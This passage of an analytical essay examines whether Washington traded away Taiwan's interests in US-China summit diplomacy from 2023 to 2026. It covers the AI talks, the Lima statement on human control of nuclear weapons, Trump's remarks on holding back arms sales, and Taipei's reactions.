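Lai Ching-te, then vice president and the DPP's candidate, used the remark against the KMT, which had been presenting the election as a choice between war and peace. He said Xi's words exposed this as an election lie. This account comes from an unfriendly source, *Taiwan's deputy leader condemned for sensationalizing Taiwan question during election* (Zhang, 2023), an article in the state-run China Daily. In it, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accuses Lai of quoting Xi out of context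 to win votes.

Lai's running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had been Taiwan's representative in Washington. TVBS News' *Hsiao Bi-khim hopes for genuine peace pledge by Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that she hoped Xi's intentions were genuinely peaceful and that she pointed to Biden's support for stability. Less is on record from the opposition candidates, Hou Yu-ih of the KMT and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party, whose parties were agreeing to run a joint ticket on the day of the summit.

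### Morris Chang in San Francisco

Taiwan's president does not attend APEC summits, so Tsai sent Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC. He talked socially with Biden and for 20 to 30 minutes with Vice President Kamala Harris, but did not talk with Xi. At a press conference on November 17, Chang called the Biden-Xi summit "a good meeting" that had helped to reduce tensions. He especially welcomed the return of military communications, which he said should contribute to stability in the strait.

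Chang had good reason to think about AI, since his company, TSMC, makes the chips on which much of it runs. But the Taiwanese Presidential Office's *APEC Leader's Representative Morris Chang holds international press conference* (2023) records no question to him or remark from him about the new AI talks. He came closest when a reporter asked about American limits on high-tech exports to China. He said he supported them from TSMC's perspective, leaving aside whether they worked.

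Tsai's four messages for her APEC envoy covered regional prosperity, the green transition, supply chains and the digital divide. The reported statements by the foreign ministry, the Presidential Office, Lai and Hsiao don't mention AI either. They had little reason to worry about it, since Biden and Xi had agreed only that officials would discuss the subject. Military contacts, Chinese interference in the election and the threat of invasion were more immediate concerns for Taiwan.

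### What worried people in Taiwan

The main worry was about Xi's intentions. James Lee, another Academia Sinica researcher, told a seminar in Washington that Xi's remark about "resolution" would "create concern in Taiwan" because it implied that Beijing would not let the dispute go on indefinitely. Van der Wees similarly concluded that Xi was no longer satisfied with the status quo.

An opinion article in the Taipei Times on November 24 warned that talk of peace could make Taiwan's voters complacent and weaken the island's defenses. Taiwan Times' *Stop Arming Taiwan To Promote Peaceful Reunification* (2023) complained that Xi had demanded an end to arms sales while Biden "sang the same old tune" about the one-China policy. It criticized Biden's answer as too routine but did not accuse him of giving anything away.

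Still, Taiwanese trust in the United States was low. In an Academia Sinica survey released around the time of the summit, only about 34 percent of respondents considered the United States trustworthy, down from more than 45 percent in 2021. Hsin-Hsin Pan, who helped run the survey, attributed the fall to the war in Ukraine and a growing awareness of what a conflict over Taiwan might look like.

### What Washington told Taipei

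Before the summit, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held on November 9, American officials said that Biden would reaffirm the one-China policy, repeat that the United States did not support Taiwan independence, and warn Xi against interfering in Taiwan's election. When a reporter asked what Biden could offer in private that he had not already offered in public, an official answered that Biden would "amplify our existing messages". When another asked what Washington had offered Xi to secure the visit, the official talked about protocol and logistics, and said that most of the discussions resembled those before other leaders' meetings.

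Taipei said it was satisfied. Four days after the call, Foreign Minister Joseph Wu said Taiwan would follow the meeting closely and that there should be no doubt about American support, Taiwan News reported. Twenty-two Republican senators were less trusting and urged Biden on November 14 not to "give an inch" on Taiwan policy, according to FAPA (2023), a Taiwanese-American lobbying group.

The day after the summit, Kurt Campbell, the senior Asia official at the National Security Council, gave an interview to Taiwanese media. He said that past understandings on Taiwan remained unchanged and that Biden had told Xi to "respect and cooperate with the winner" of the election, as Taiwan News reported. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the same day that nothing in the talks would move American support for Taiwan "in a different direction", according to The Washington Times (2023).

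There seems to be no public record of private briefings for Taipei that month. Taiwan's foreign ministry does not usually discuss such contacts. When reporters asked about defense talks with Washington after a Biden-Xi meeting in 2021, it declined to give details and said only that Taiwan and the United States had various channels for communication (Taipei Times, 2021). Taipei may have based its public statements entirely on the White House readout and Biden's news conference.

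### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The AI talks began in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after the summit. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that an American official said beforehand that the delegations would exchange views on technical risks, especially those of advanced systems, and would not focus on "any particular deliverables".

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The lists of participating agencies include the US Commerce Department and China's science and technology ministry but neither country's defense ministry, so the delegations were not equipped to negotiate over drones or nuclear command.

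Each side told the other how it was managing the risks of AI, then complained about the other's actions. The Americans raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*), but Watson did not specify the misuse (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, much as Bishop had predicted. Geopolitechs (2024), which translated the Chinese readout, described the result as very limited consensus and no agreement.

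The two governments set no date for a second round in their statements, and none took place while Biden was president. The first meeting was the only direct result of the promise made at Woodside.

### Whether Taiwan paid for the AI talks

Neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions Taiwan. When Chinese officials wanted something in return for cooperating on AI, they asked for relief from technology restrictions. Such relief could affect Taiwan indirectly, through its chip industry, but it would not be a concession on arms sales or independence.

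Observable American policy toward Taiwan also stayed the same. Reuters' *China's Xi pressed Biden to alter language on Taiwan* (2024) reported that Xi had asked Biden at Woodside to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence, but in October 2024 an American official told VOA (2024) that Washington still "does not support" independence. Washington also kept its custom of sending former officials to Taipei after an election. Two days before the January 2024 vote, an official said that it would "maintain that precedent", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Taiwan Elections* (2024).

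Biden may have made Xi a secret promise about Taiwan, as Nixon did with Zhou Enlai. But a promise that changed neither what Washington said about Taiwan nor what it did over the following year would have been of little use to Beijing. The more serious objection is that Woodside was an easy test of whether Washington would trade away Taiwan's interests. Biden obtained only an agreement to talk about a subject that Xi also wanted to discuss, so he had little reason to give up anything for it.

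## The Lima summit of 2024, nuclear risk and Taiwan's reaction

On July 17, 2024, eight months after the Woodside summit, China's foreign ministry announced that it was putting off further nuclear arms-control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had objected to those sales for decades, but now it was openly making nuclear talks depend on them.

### What China suspended

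Chinese and American officials had met only once in these talks, in Washington on November 6, 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales* called that meeting the first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, led the Chinese delegation, and Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American one.

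The two sides wanted different things. According to Kulacki's *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (2024), the Americans hoped to learn more about China's present and future nuclear forces, but a senior US official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating their country as a strategic competitor. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*.

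Lin Jian, the foreign ministry spokesman who announced the suspension, said that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's "repeated protest". He said China would talk again if Washington respected its "core interests", a term Beijing applies above all to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had approved since the November meeting. They included F-16 parts, military electronics, drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. In April Biden had also signed a law providing $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

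State Department spokesman Matthew Miller responded the same day that tying nuclear talks to arms for Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and increases the risk of an arms race.

This is the clearest case of Beijing making nuclear-risk cooperation conditional on US policy toward Taiwan. A Chinese official named the American policy that had to change and said what China would withhold until it did. Beijing had cut off military contacts in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei, but in 2024 it objected to a continuing policy that American law requires in some form, so Washington could not resolve the dispute by waiting for tempers to cool.

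Beijing may still have had other reasons. Kulacki, who works on East Asia at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that Lin also complained of other American actions that had damaged trust. He thinks that technology restrictions, tariffs, US military activity near China and an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in March 2024 all contributed to the decision. After that meeting, a veteran Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". Wang (2024) reports in *Arms control consultations with US halted*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that American officials had told reporters before July 17 that China had declined a second round. Lin may therefore have been giving a public reason for a refusal that Beijing had already decided on. China also has far fewer warheads than the United States and little to gain from describing them.

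Even if the announcement was a pretext, it showed what Beijing would ask for. In return, Lin offered little more than the prospect of another round of talks, though the first had produced nothing. To get it, a president would have had to limit arms sales to Taiwan. The Biden administration instead approved nearly $2 billion more in October 2024, including an advanced air-defense missile system.

### The human-control statement

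Three weeks after that approval, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, during the APEC summit. Trump had won the American election 11 days earlier, and this was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president.

The summit's main new result was a single sentence on nuclear weapons. The White House (2024) reported that the leaders had "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording, except that the two presidents "stressed" the need. The American readout adds that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's first account omits this, but the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published a few hours later, includes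 something very close to it and also uses "affirmed". The two governments published matching texts on this subject, but not on Taiwan.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. In the White House (2024) transcript, he called it a basic principle to build on and said he knew of no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also distinguished the statement from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

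The sentence is a weak commitment. Each president affirmed a need, but neither promised to do or stop doing anything in particular. The statement also has no means of verification, and an inspector could not easily confirm such a promise anyway, since it concerns software and procedures inside the most secret part of each country's armed forces.

Neither government defined "human control", which on a loose reading could include a leader having three minutes to accept a computer's recommendation. The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyze the radar and satellite data that warn of an attack, choose targets or help route the order to launch. A passage that Washington had dropped from its 2023 declaration on military AI went further, calling for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.

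Still, Beijing had changed its position. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to endorse a document on AI and nuclear weapons from a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside." China had now joined the United States in a statement about nuclear risk only four months after suspending nuclear talks over Taiwan, and while the arms sales continued. The link it drew in July between nuclear talks and arms sales was evidently not absolute, though it may simply not have applied to a sentence that required so little of Beijing. The suspended consultations did not resume while Biden was in office.

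### Xi's red lines and Biden's answer

Xi listed four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. According to the Chinese readout, he called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. American officials used "guardrails" for measures to keep a crisis from escalating, such as military hotlines. Xi used it to mean American restraint on the subjects Beijing cared about most.

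Xi had already set out the red lines in Bali in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the Chinese readout unusual, partly because it attributed remarks to Xi so directly. The Mandarin version gives his thoughts on the future of relations in the first person.

Xi said that peace in the Taiwan Strait and "separatist activities" were as irreconcilable as water and fire. He asked Washington to see "the true nature of Lai Ching-te" and his party, to oppose Taiwan independence "unequivocally" and to support peaceful reunification. At Woodside, Xi had also asked Biden to state that the United States opposed independence.

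Biden did not give Xi what he wanted. In the Chinese account, he said that the United States "does not support" independence, which was the existing American position, and that it did not use its Taiwan policy to compete with China. The White House again left these remarks out of its readout. It reported that the one-China policy was unchanged and named the Six Assurances among the documents that guide it. Biden repeated that the United States opposed unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. At Woodside he had asked China for restraint in its military activity around Taiwan. In Lima he went a little further and called for "an end to destabilizing PRC military activity".

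Neither readout connects the human-control statement with Taiwan. The two subjects appear in separate passages, and the Chinese readout includes AI among the areas of agreement.

### Taipei's reaction

Taiwan's foreign ministry thanked Biden on November 17. It repeated the White House readout's remarks on Taiwan almost line by line, as it had done after Woodside (*MOFA thanks US, Japan for supporting cross-strait peace*, Taiwan Today, 2024). The ministry also thanked Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, who had raised China's military activities with Xi in Lima, and cited a joint statement on the strait by Japan, South Korea and the United States. Having several governments on record matters to Taipei because one president cannot then quietly change the wording alone.

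The ministry was much less polite about Beijing. According to the Taipei Times, it said the Chinese foreign ministry's release contained misleading claims about Taiwan and its relations with the United States, and restated that the ROC and the PRC "are not subordinate to each other".

The Mainland Affairs Council responded to Xi's red lines by calling his remarks "contrary to the facts" and accusing him of "deliberately setting limits on Taiwan-U.S. relations", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rebuts remarks made by China's Xi at APEC meeting with Biden*. This was the closest a Taiwanese agency came to describing the fear of a trade. If Washington accepted that good relations with China depended on respecting Xi's red line on Taiwan, Beijing would gain a say over what the United States did with Taipei, even if the United States and China never negotiated a specific exchange.

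The Presidential Office was less vocal. On November 18 its spokesperson, Karen Kuo, thanked foreign governments for their attention to the Taiwan Strait, but she was responding to a meeting of the American, Japanese and Australian defense ministers in Darwin, not to the Lima summit (Taiwan's Presidential Office's *Presidential Office responds to joint statement following trilateral meeting* (2024)).

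In their reported comments, Taiwan's foreign ministry and Mainland Affairs Council did not mention the human-control statement. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and would gain from anything that made a nuclear war over the strait less likely, so it had no reason to object. It also had little reason to praise an agreement that the United States and China had made without consulting it.

Biden had two months left in office, and people in Taiwan worried mainly about his successor, Donald Trump. In an interview published the day before China suspended the nuclear talks, Trump had said that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defense. Taiwanese media looked to his appointments for signs of his policy on Taiwan. Focus Taiwan published the council's rebuttal and, on the same day, a story about Mike Waltz, Trump's choice for national security adviser, with the words "touts Taiwan's importance"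 in the headline.

Hioe (2026) explains in *APEC Trilateral Summit* that Taiwan's government had long urged Washington to keep supporting Ukraine because it believed Taiwanese would be more willing to resist China if they trusted American support. A week after the Lima summit, former president Tsai Ing-wen said that helping Ukraine should come before helping Taiwan. If Trump settled the war in Ukraine without consulting Kyiv, people in Taipei could imagine him deciding Taiwan's future the same way.

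When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI statement, he said, "No, obviously not." The Biden administration also could not assure Taiwan that Trump would stand by anything Biden had told Xi about the island.

### Arms, wording and Lai's stopovers after Lima

The Biden administration kept approving arms sales and military aid to Taiwan in its last two months, which suggests that Biden had not made a concession on Taiwan in exchange for the human-control statement. On November 29, less than two weeks after the summit, it approved about $385 million in F-16 parts, radar support and communications equipment. On December 20, Biden authorized $571 million in military aid, and the State Department approved a further $295 million in sales.

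Lai's travel was a second test, because Beijing objects whenever a Taiwanese president visits American soil. Washington allows such visits as "transits", or stopovers on the way elsewhere. Lai landed in Hawaii on November 30 at the start of a tour of Taiwan's Pacific allies, and later stopped in Guam, an American territory. During the trip he spoke by phone with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. The stops were less provocative because they were far from Washington and New York, but they were also on the natural route to the Pacific islands. Beijing did not act as if it had won a concession. According to Taiwan's defense ministry, China sent its largest fleet in nearly three decades into the region's waters in December.

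The United States did not shift its official wording toward Beijing's position either. Biden's administration kept saying that it "does not support" Taiwan independence. In February 2025, under Trump, the State Department removed even that phrase from its fact sheet on Taiwan, which pleased Taipei and angered Beijing.

All this makes a trade at Lima very unlikely, though an outgoing president is a poor test of whether the United States would make one. Beijing knew that Biden could not bind Trump, so a private promise from him would have had little value. Biden also had little reason to offer a concession, because the United States already had a policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China gave up no weapon or capability by agreeing.

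### Trump's "denuclearization" proposal

Trump wanted China to go beyond a principle and join an agreement to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired on February 5, 2026. On April 29 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomatic sources told Arms Control Today that they could not confirm delivery of a written proposal.

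Flying home from his summit with Xi in Beijing on May 15, Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response", but added, "I don't want to say anybody committed." The idea was a pact capping the number of warheads that the United States, Russia and China could each have, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

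Beijing did not confirm any of this. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. He said that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House repeated the phrase in its fact sheet. Arms-control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Beijing used it to describe the whole relationship, including politics and trade. An American official could therefore interpret the phrase as progress on nuclear weapons, even though it did not commit China to anything on them.

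On the same flight, Trump said he and Xi had also discussed arms sales to Taiwan, and that day he told Fox News that a large arms package he was holding back was "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say he wanted a nuclear agreement in exchange. But he was asking Beijing for nuclear limits while openly treating Taiwan's weapons as something to bargain with, and Biden had done neither in Lima.

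### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on November 19, 2026, in the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders. The prospect had alarmed people in Taiwan. Hioe writes that it was widely compared to Yalta, the 1945 conference at which the American, British and Soviet leaders settled the affairs of other nations without them. The comparison is especially painful for Taiwan because Yalta also gave the Soviet Union privileges in Manchuria without the consent of Chiang Kai-shek's government, which later fled to the island.

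The leaders issued a declaration of four short points, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including these three countries, had already issued the statement about nuclear war in January 2022. The promised dialogue has no date or agenda. The declaration sets no limit on warheads, and it does not repeat the human-control statement or mention AI.

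Some of the caution comes from the gap in arsenal sizes. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so an equal cap would either require enormous American and Russian cuts or allow China to build many more. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

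Xi also called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" among the three countries, according to *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026). His government had shut down military contacts in 2022 and nuclear consultations in 2024 because of Taiwan. Beijing could do the same to any new mechanism unless it agreed to keep the mechanism running through a dispute over the island, and the declaration contains no such commitment.

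Taiwan does not appear in the declaration, and Hioe concludes that the three-way talks did not address it in any substantive way. It did come up when Trump and Xi met alone earlier that day. According to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), a copy of Beijing's readout, Xi said that the United States "should keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. A few sentences later in the readout, he asked for closer coordination to ensure that AI is "always under human control", a broader goal than the one he and Biden had set for nuclear weapons. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan independence. If that is accurate, Trump kept the formula Biden had used in Lima.

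In Lima, Xi had asked the United States to change its position. The word "keep" in Shenzhen suggests that he was content with at least part of what it was doing, most likely the White House's continued hold on the $14 billion arms package.

This is the closest the nuclear talks have come to the trade that Taipei fears. In 2024 China refused to discuss nuclear weapons because arms sales to Taiwan continued, and in 2026 it agreed to discuss them while a large sale was on hold. A bargain could explain that sequence, but so could other factors. Xi was hosting the summit and wanted a result, the new dialogue included Russia, unlike the one he had suspended, and the promise was too vague to be worth much. Trump had also described the arms package as leverage over China in general, without tying it to nuclear talks. No official from any of the three governments has described an exchange.

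A few hours before Xinhua published Xi's warning, Taiwan's government played down the Shenzhen talks, saying that Taiwan was not their focus. Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi told reporters in Taipei that the United States "very much understands our defense needs", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Asked about arms, he cited Rubio's remark that military sales to any country required the same careful consideration.

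Hioe is less reassured. He suspects a scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, limited Trump's freedom to make deals with China that month, and he doubts Taiwan will be so lucky again. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

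## Arms sales to Taiwan as an item for bargaining

By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the White House had been holding back the $14 billion arms package for about ten months. Trump had not canceled it, and his officials kept saying that American policy had not changed. Under the procedure for selling arms abroad, a president can hold up a sale for as long as he likes by not sending one document.

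### The steps of a sale

Taiwan buys most of its major American weapons through the Foreign Military Sales program, in which the US government orders them from the manufacturer and sells them on. A large sale goes through six steps:

1. Taiwan sends Washington a formal request.
2. The State and Defense departments review whether Taiwan needs the weapon, whether the United States can supply it and how the sale would affect American policy. The State Department also shows the plan informally to the leaders of the two congressional committees on foreign affairs.
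3. The administration decides whether to go ahead. Officials can settle this without the president, but he can also take the decision himself.
4. The administration formally notifies Congress, which then has 30 days to pass a resolution against the sale. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way.
5. The two governments sign a letter of offer and acceptance, which sets the price and schedule, and the US military awards contracts to manufacturers.
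6. The manufacturers build the weapons, and Taiwan receives them, often in batches.

The president can stop a sale most easily just before formally notifying Congress, because the law sets no deadline for sending the notice. Congress's own deadline starts only when the notice arrives. Committee leaders can complain that a notice is late, but they cannot send it themselves. Stopping a sale after both governments have signed would be far more conspicuous, since Washington would be going back on a written deal.

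The $14 billion package has stalled. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, but the White House never followed with a formal notice. ABC News and others have written that Congress "approved" the package that month, which overstates its progress.

Sales can also take years after the notice, usually for more ordinary reasons. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026), published by a research project at George Mason University, reports that at the end of October 2026 Taiwan was waiting for $30.16 billion in weapons that had already passed this step. The largest item was an $8 billion order for 66 F-16 fighters, which Trump had approved in his first term. The first two landed in Taiwan on October 2, 2026. A hold of several months therefore makes Taiwan lose its place in a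 long queue, but does not deprive it of weapons it could use this year.

### The delays of 2025 and the December package

American presidents have held up arms for Taiwan before. The German Marshall Fund counts the present hold as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after those of 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15. It finds that the reason was often concern that supporting Taiwan would hinder cooperation with Beijing.

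In the first reported case of Trump's second term, he declined in the summer of 2025 to approve more than $400 million in military aid for Taiwan while he was seeking a trade deal and a meeting with Xi, according to a Washington Post report that September. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Two weeks later his administration approved its first arms sale to Taiwan, $330 million in aircraft parts.

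On December 17, 2025, the State Department announced a much bigger package, worth a record $11.1 billion. About $8 billion of that was for artillery: $4.05 billion for HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launchers and their missiles, and $4.03 billion for self-propelled howitzers. Another $1.1 billion was for ALTIUS drones and loitering munitions, and about $730 million was for Javelin and TOW anti-tank missiles. *How to Ensure that $11 Billion in Potential Arms Sales Would Actually Help Taiwan* (Kuo, Hart and colleagues, 2026) examines the package.

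The package surprised Chinese officials, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favors a more restrained American foreign policy. It looked to them like a betrayal because it came so soon after a friendly meeting in Busan and during a truce in the trade war. China held large military drills around Taiwan before the end of the month.

This sale is the best evidence that Trump will not always put Beijing's goodwill ahead of Taiwan's defense. He approved the largest package ever even though he had a truce to protect. But the sale may also have taught Beijing to press its case before the next package reached Congress.

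The December sale has continued to progress since then. Taiwan's defense ministry issued a $3.92 billion contract in April 2026, probably for the rocket launchers, with completion expected in December 2032. It signed for the ALTIUS drones in August. O'Connor and colleagues expect the howitzers to start arriving in 2030.

### The $14 billion package

The next package, which became public in February 2026, is mainly for air defense. According to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), it includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar. Taiwan wants all three for the T-Dome, a layered system meant to stop Chinese aircraft and missiles. Other accounts add NASAMS (a shorter-range air-defense system), anti-drone weapons and more anti-tank missiles.

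Taiwan's domestic politics also slowed the arms purchases. The government needed the opposition-controlled legislature to pass a special budget for the weapons. In January the Taiwan People's Party proposed a bill to fund nearly all of the December package, but not its battlefield communications network. Some KMT legislators argued that Taiwan should fund only weapons that Washington had formally approved. In May the legislature passed a $25 billion budget that covered both the December package and the pending one.

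Rush Doshi, a China specialist who worked in the Biden White House, points out that if Trump never approves the package, the KMT skeptics will have been right, and the next special budget will be much harder to pass (Doshi, in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*). Lai's government had also increased defense spending, as the United States had urged, and then had to wait for US approval to buy the weapons.

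### What Trump said in Beijing

Before his summit with Xi in May 2026, Trump said he would talk to him about arms sales to Taiwan. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says ‘made no committment’ to Xi on Taiwan* (2026) described this as a departure from Washington's earlier insistence that it would not consult Beijing about them. On May 15, Trump gave two accounts of the conversation.

The first was in a Fox News interview with Bret Baier, recorded that morning in Beijing. Baier asked whether the weapons were moving forward. Trump said that he had not approved them, that he might or might not, and that he would not say what his decision depended on. When Baier suggested that Xi must be pleased, Trump answered, "I'm holding that in abeyance, and it depends on China." He called the package, which he valued at $12 billion, "a very good negotiating chip for us". In the transcript, Senate Democrats' *Bret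 Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026), he does not say what he wanted in exchange. Asked whether American policy had changed, he said that nothing had changed.

Trump gave the second account to reporters on the flight home. One of them reminded him of the Six Assurances of 1982 and said it sounded as though he had consulted China. "1980s is a long way," Trump replied, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He said that Xi had raised the matter, and he asked whether he was supposed to refuse to discuss it "because I have an agreement that was signed in 1982", although nobody signed the Six Assurances. He said that he and Xi had talked about the arms sales "in great detail" but that he had "made no commitment either way".

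Trump promised a decision fairly soon but said he first had to speak to the person "that's running Taiwan", whom he did not name. No sitting American president had publicly spoken to a Taiwanese president since 1979, so a call to Lai would have angered Beijing at least as much as many arms sales do. When reporters asked on June 5 whether he still planned to talk to Lai, he said, "I'll always talk to him," according to the Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026).

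Trump's remarks leave it unclear how far his conversation with Xi went. He said that he had only heard Xi out on independence, but discussing arms sales in great detail usually involves more than listening. Neither the White House readout nor the fact sheet mentioned Taiwan.

When reporters asked about Iran, Trump said he had not asked Xi for help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz, because "when you ask for favors, you have to do favors in return". Taipei worries about this kind of exchange.

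### Whether he broke the second assurance

The second of the Six Assurances is that Washington "has not agreed" to consult Beijing about arms for Taiwan. Doshi argues that successive presidents treated this as a binding precedent and that Trump dismissed it. In *The Trump Administration’s Taiwan Arms Freeze Is a Gift to Xi Jinping*, the Center for American Progress accuses him of a "cavalier abandonment" of the assurances. The German Marshall Fund says more mildly that his position is at odds with the spirit of the assurances.

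The best evidence for the fear that arms sales are open to bargaining is the phrase "it depends on China". If Trump's decision on the sales depends on China, then Beijing influences it before he makes it, whether or not anyone calls that consultation.

The administration defends discussing arms sales with Beijing as normal, since China always complains about them. Trump also said he had agreed to nothing, and the 1982 sentence is about what the United States has agreed to. His announcement before the trip that he planned to discuss the sales weakens this defense.

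Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia program at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, defends Trump differently. He concedes that Trump departed from the usual script but considers the departure "wholly justified", in effect arguing for giving up the old practice.

Trump's defenders could also cite Reagan's secret memo, which made arms sales depend on the threat from China. But Trump never claimed that the threat had shrunk. He spoke of the weapons as a way to get the United States a better deal.

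Trump probably didn't break the literal wording of any of the Six Assurances in May. He set no end date for arms sales, and he said he promised Xi nothing. His remarks are harder to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which only Taiwan's needs should count, because using arms sales as a negotiating chip means weighing what China would give in return. But the act sets no deadline for sales, so nobody can point to a day on which Trump violated it.

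### Taiwan's reply

The "negotiating chip" remark made people in Taiwan more anxious, as Mistreanu (2026) reported in *Trump's comment about negotiations on Taiwan heightens concerns over China*. The government's public response was restrained. It reminded Trump of American commitments but treated the sale as delayed and still going ahead.

On May 22 Taiwan said that Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee (2026), *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*). This may well have been true. If the White House does not send a notice to Congress, there is no decision to pass on to Taipei.

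In June, Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, expected the US$14 billion arms package to move ahead (Dang, *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*, 2026). In late September, with the package still on hold, Taiwan's defense minister said that American arms sales were unchanged (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

Lai's officials had good reason to be polite. They needed Trump's approval, and he had already told Fox News that Taiwan had "somebody there now that wants to go independent", meaning Lai. A public quarrel could have confirmed Trump's view of Lai. It would also have helped the KMT legislators who had doubted the weapons would ever come.

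Members of Lai's party spoke a little more freely about the stakes. Wang Ting-yu, a senior DPP lawmaker, told AFP the sale would show Beijing that it would not face "Taiwan alone" if it attacked. On that view, an unexplained delay does harm even if all the weapons eventually arrive.

### Washington's explanations

American officials gave differing accounts of the delay. In May, Hung Cao, the acting secretary of the Navy, said the administration was "doing a pause" on arms sales because of the war with Iran, which was using up American munitions. On June 3, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate hearing that "paused" was the wrong word. He said the administration was still reviewing the package and that policy toward Taiwan had not changed, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’* (2026).

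Michael DeSombre, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, made the fullest attempt to repair the damage on June 25. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Trump supported the Six Assurances, that the conversation with Xi did not depart from them and that American policy had not changed. But he would not say when the administration would approve the package, Sim reported.

DeSombre's testimony put the administration on record in support of the assurances after the president had dismissed them. But it did not withdraw Trump's "negotiating chip" remark, and an assistant secretary cannot bind a president who makes the decision himself. Taipei and Beijing therefore each had a US statement to cite.

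Taiwan's supporters in Congress kept predicting that the package would come soon. On August 4 Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, said he expected Trump to submit it soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales to Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026)). Trump had not notified Congress of the package by the end of August.

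### Beijing's pressure before the September summit

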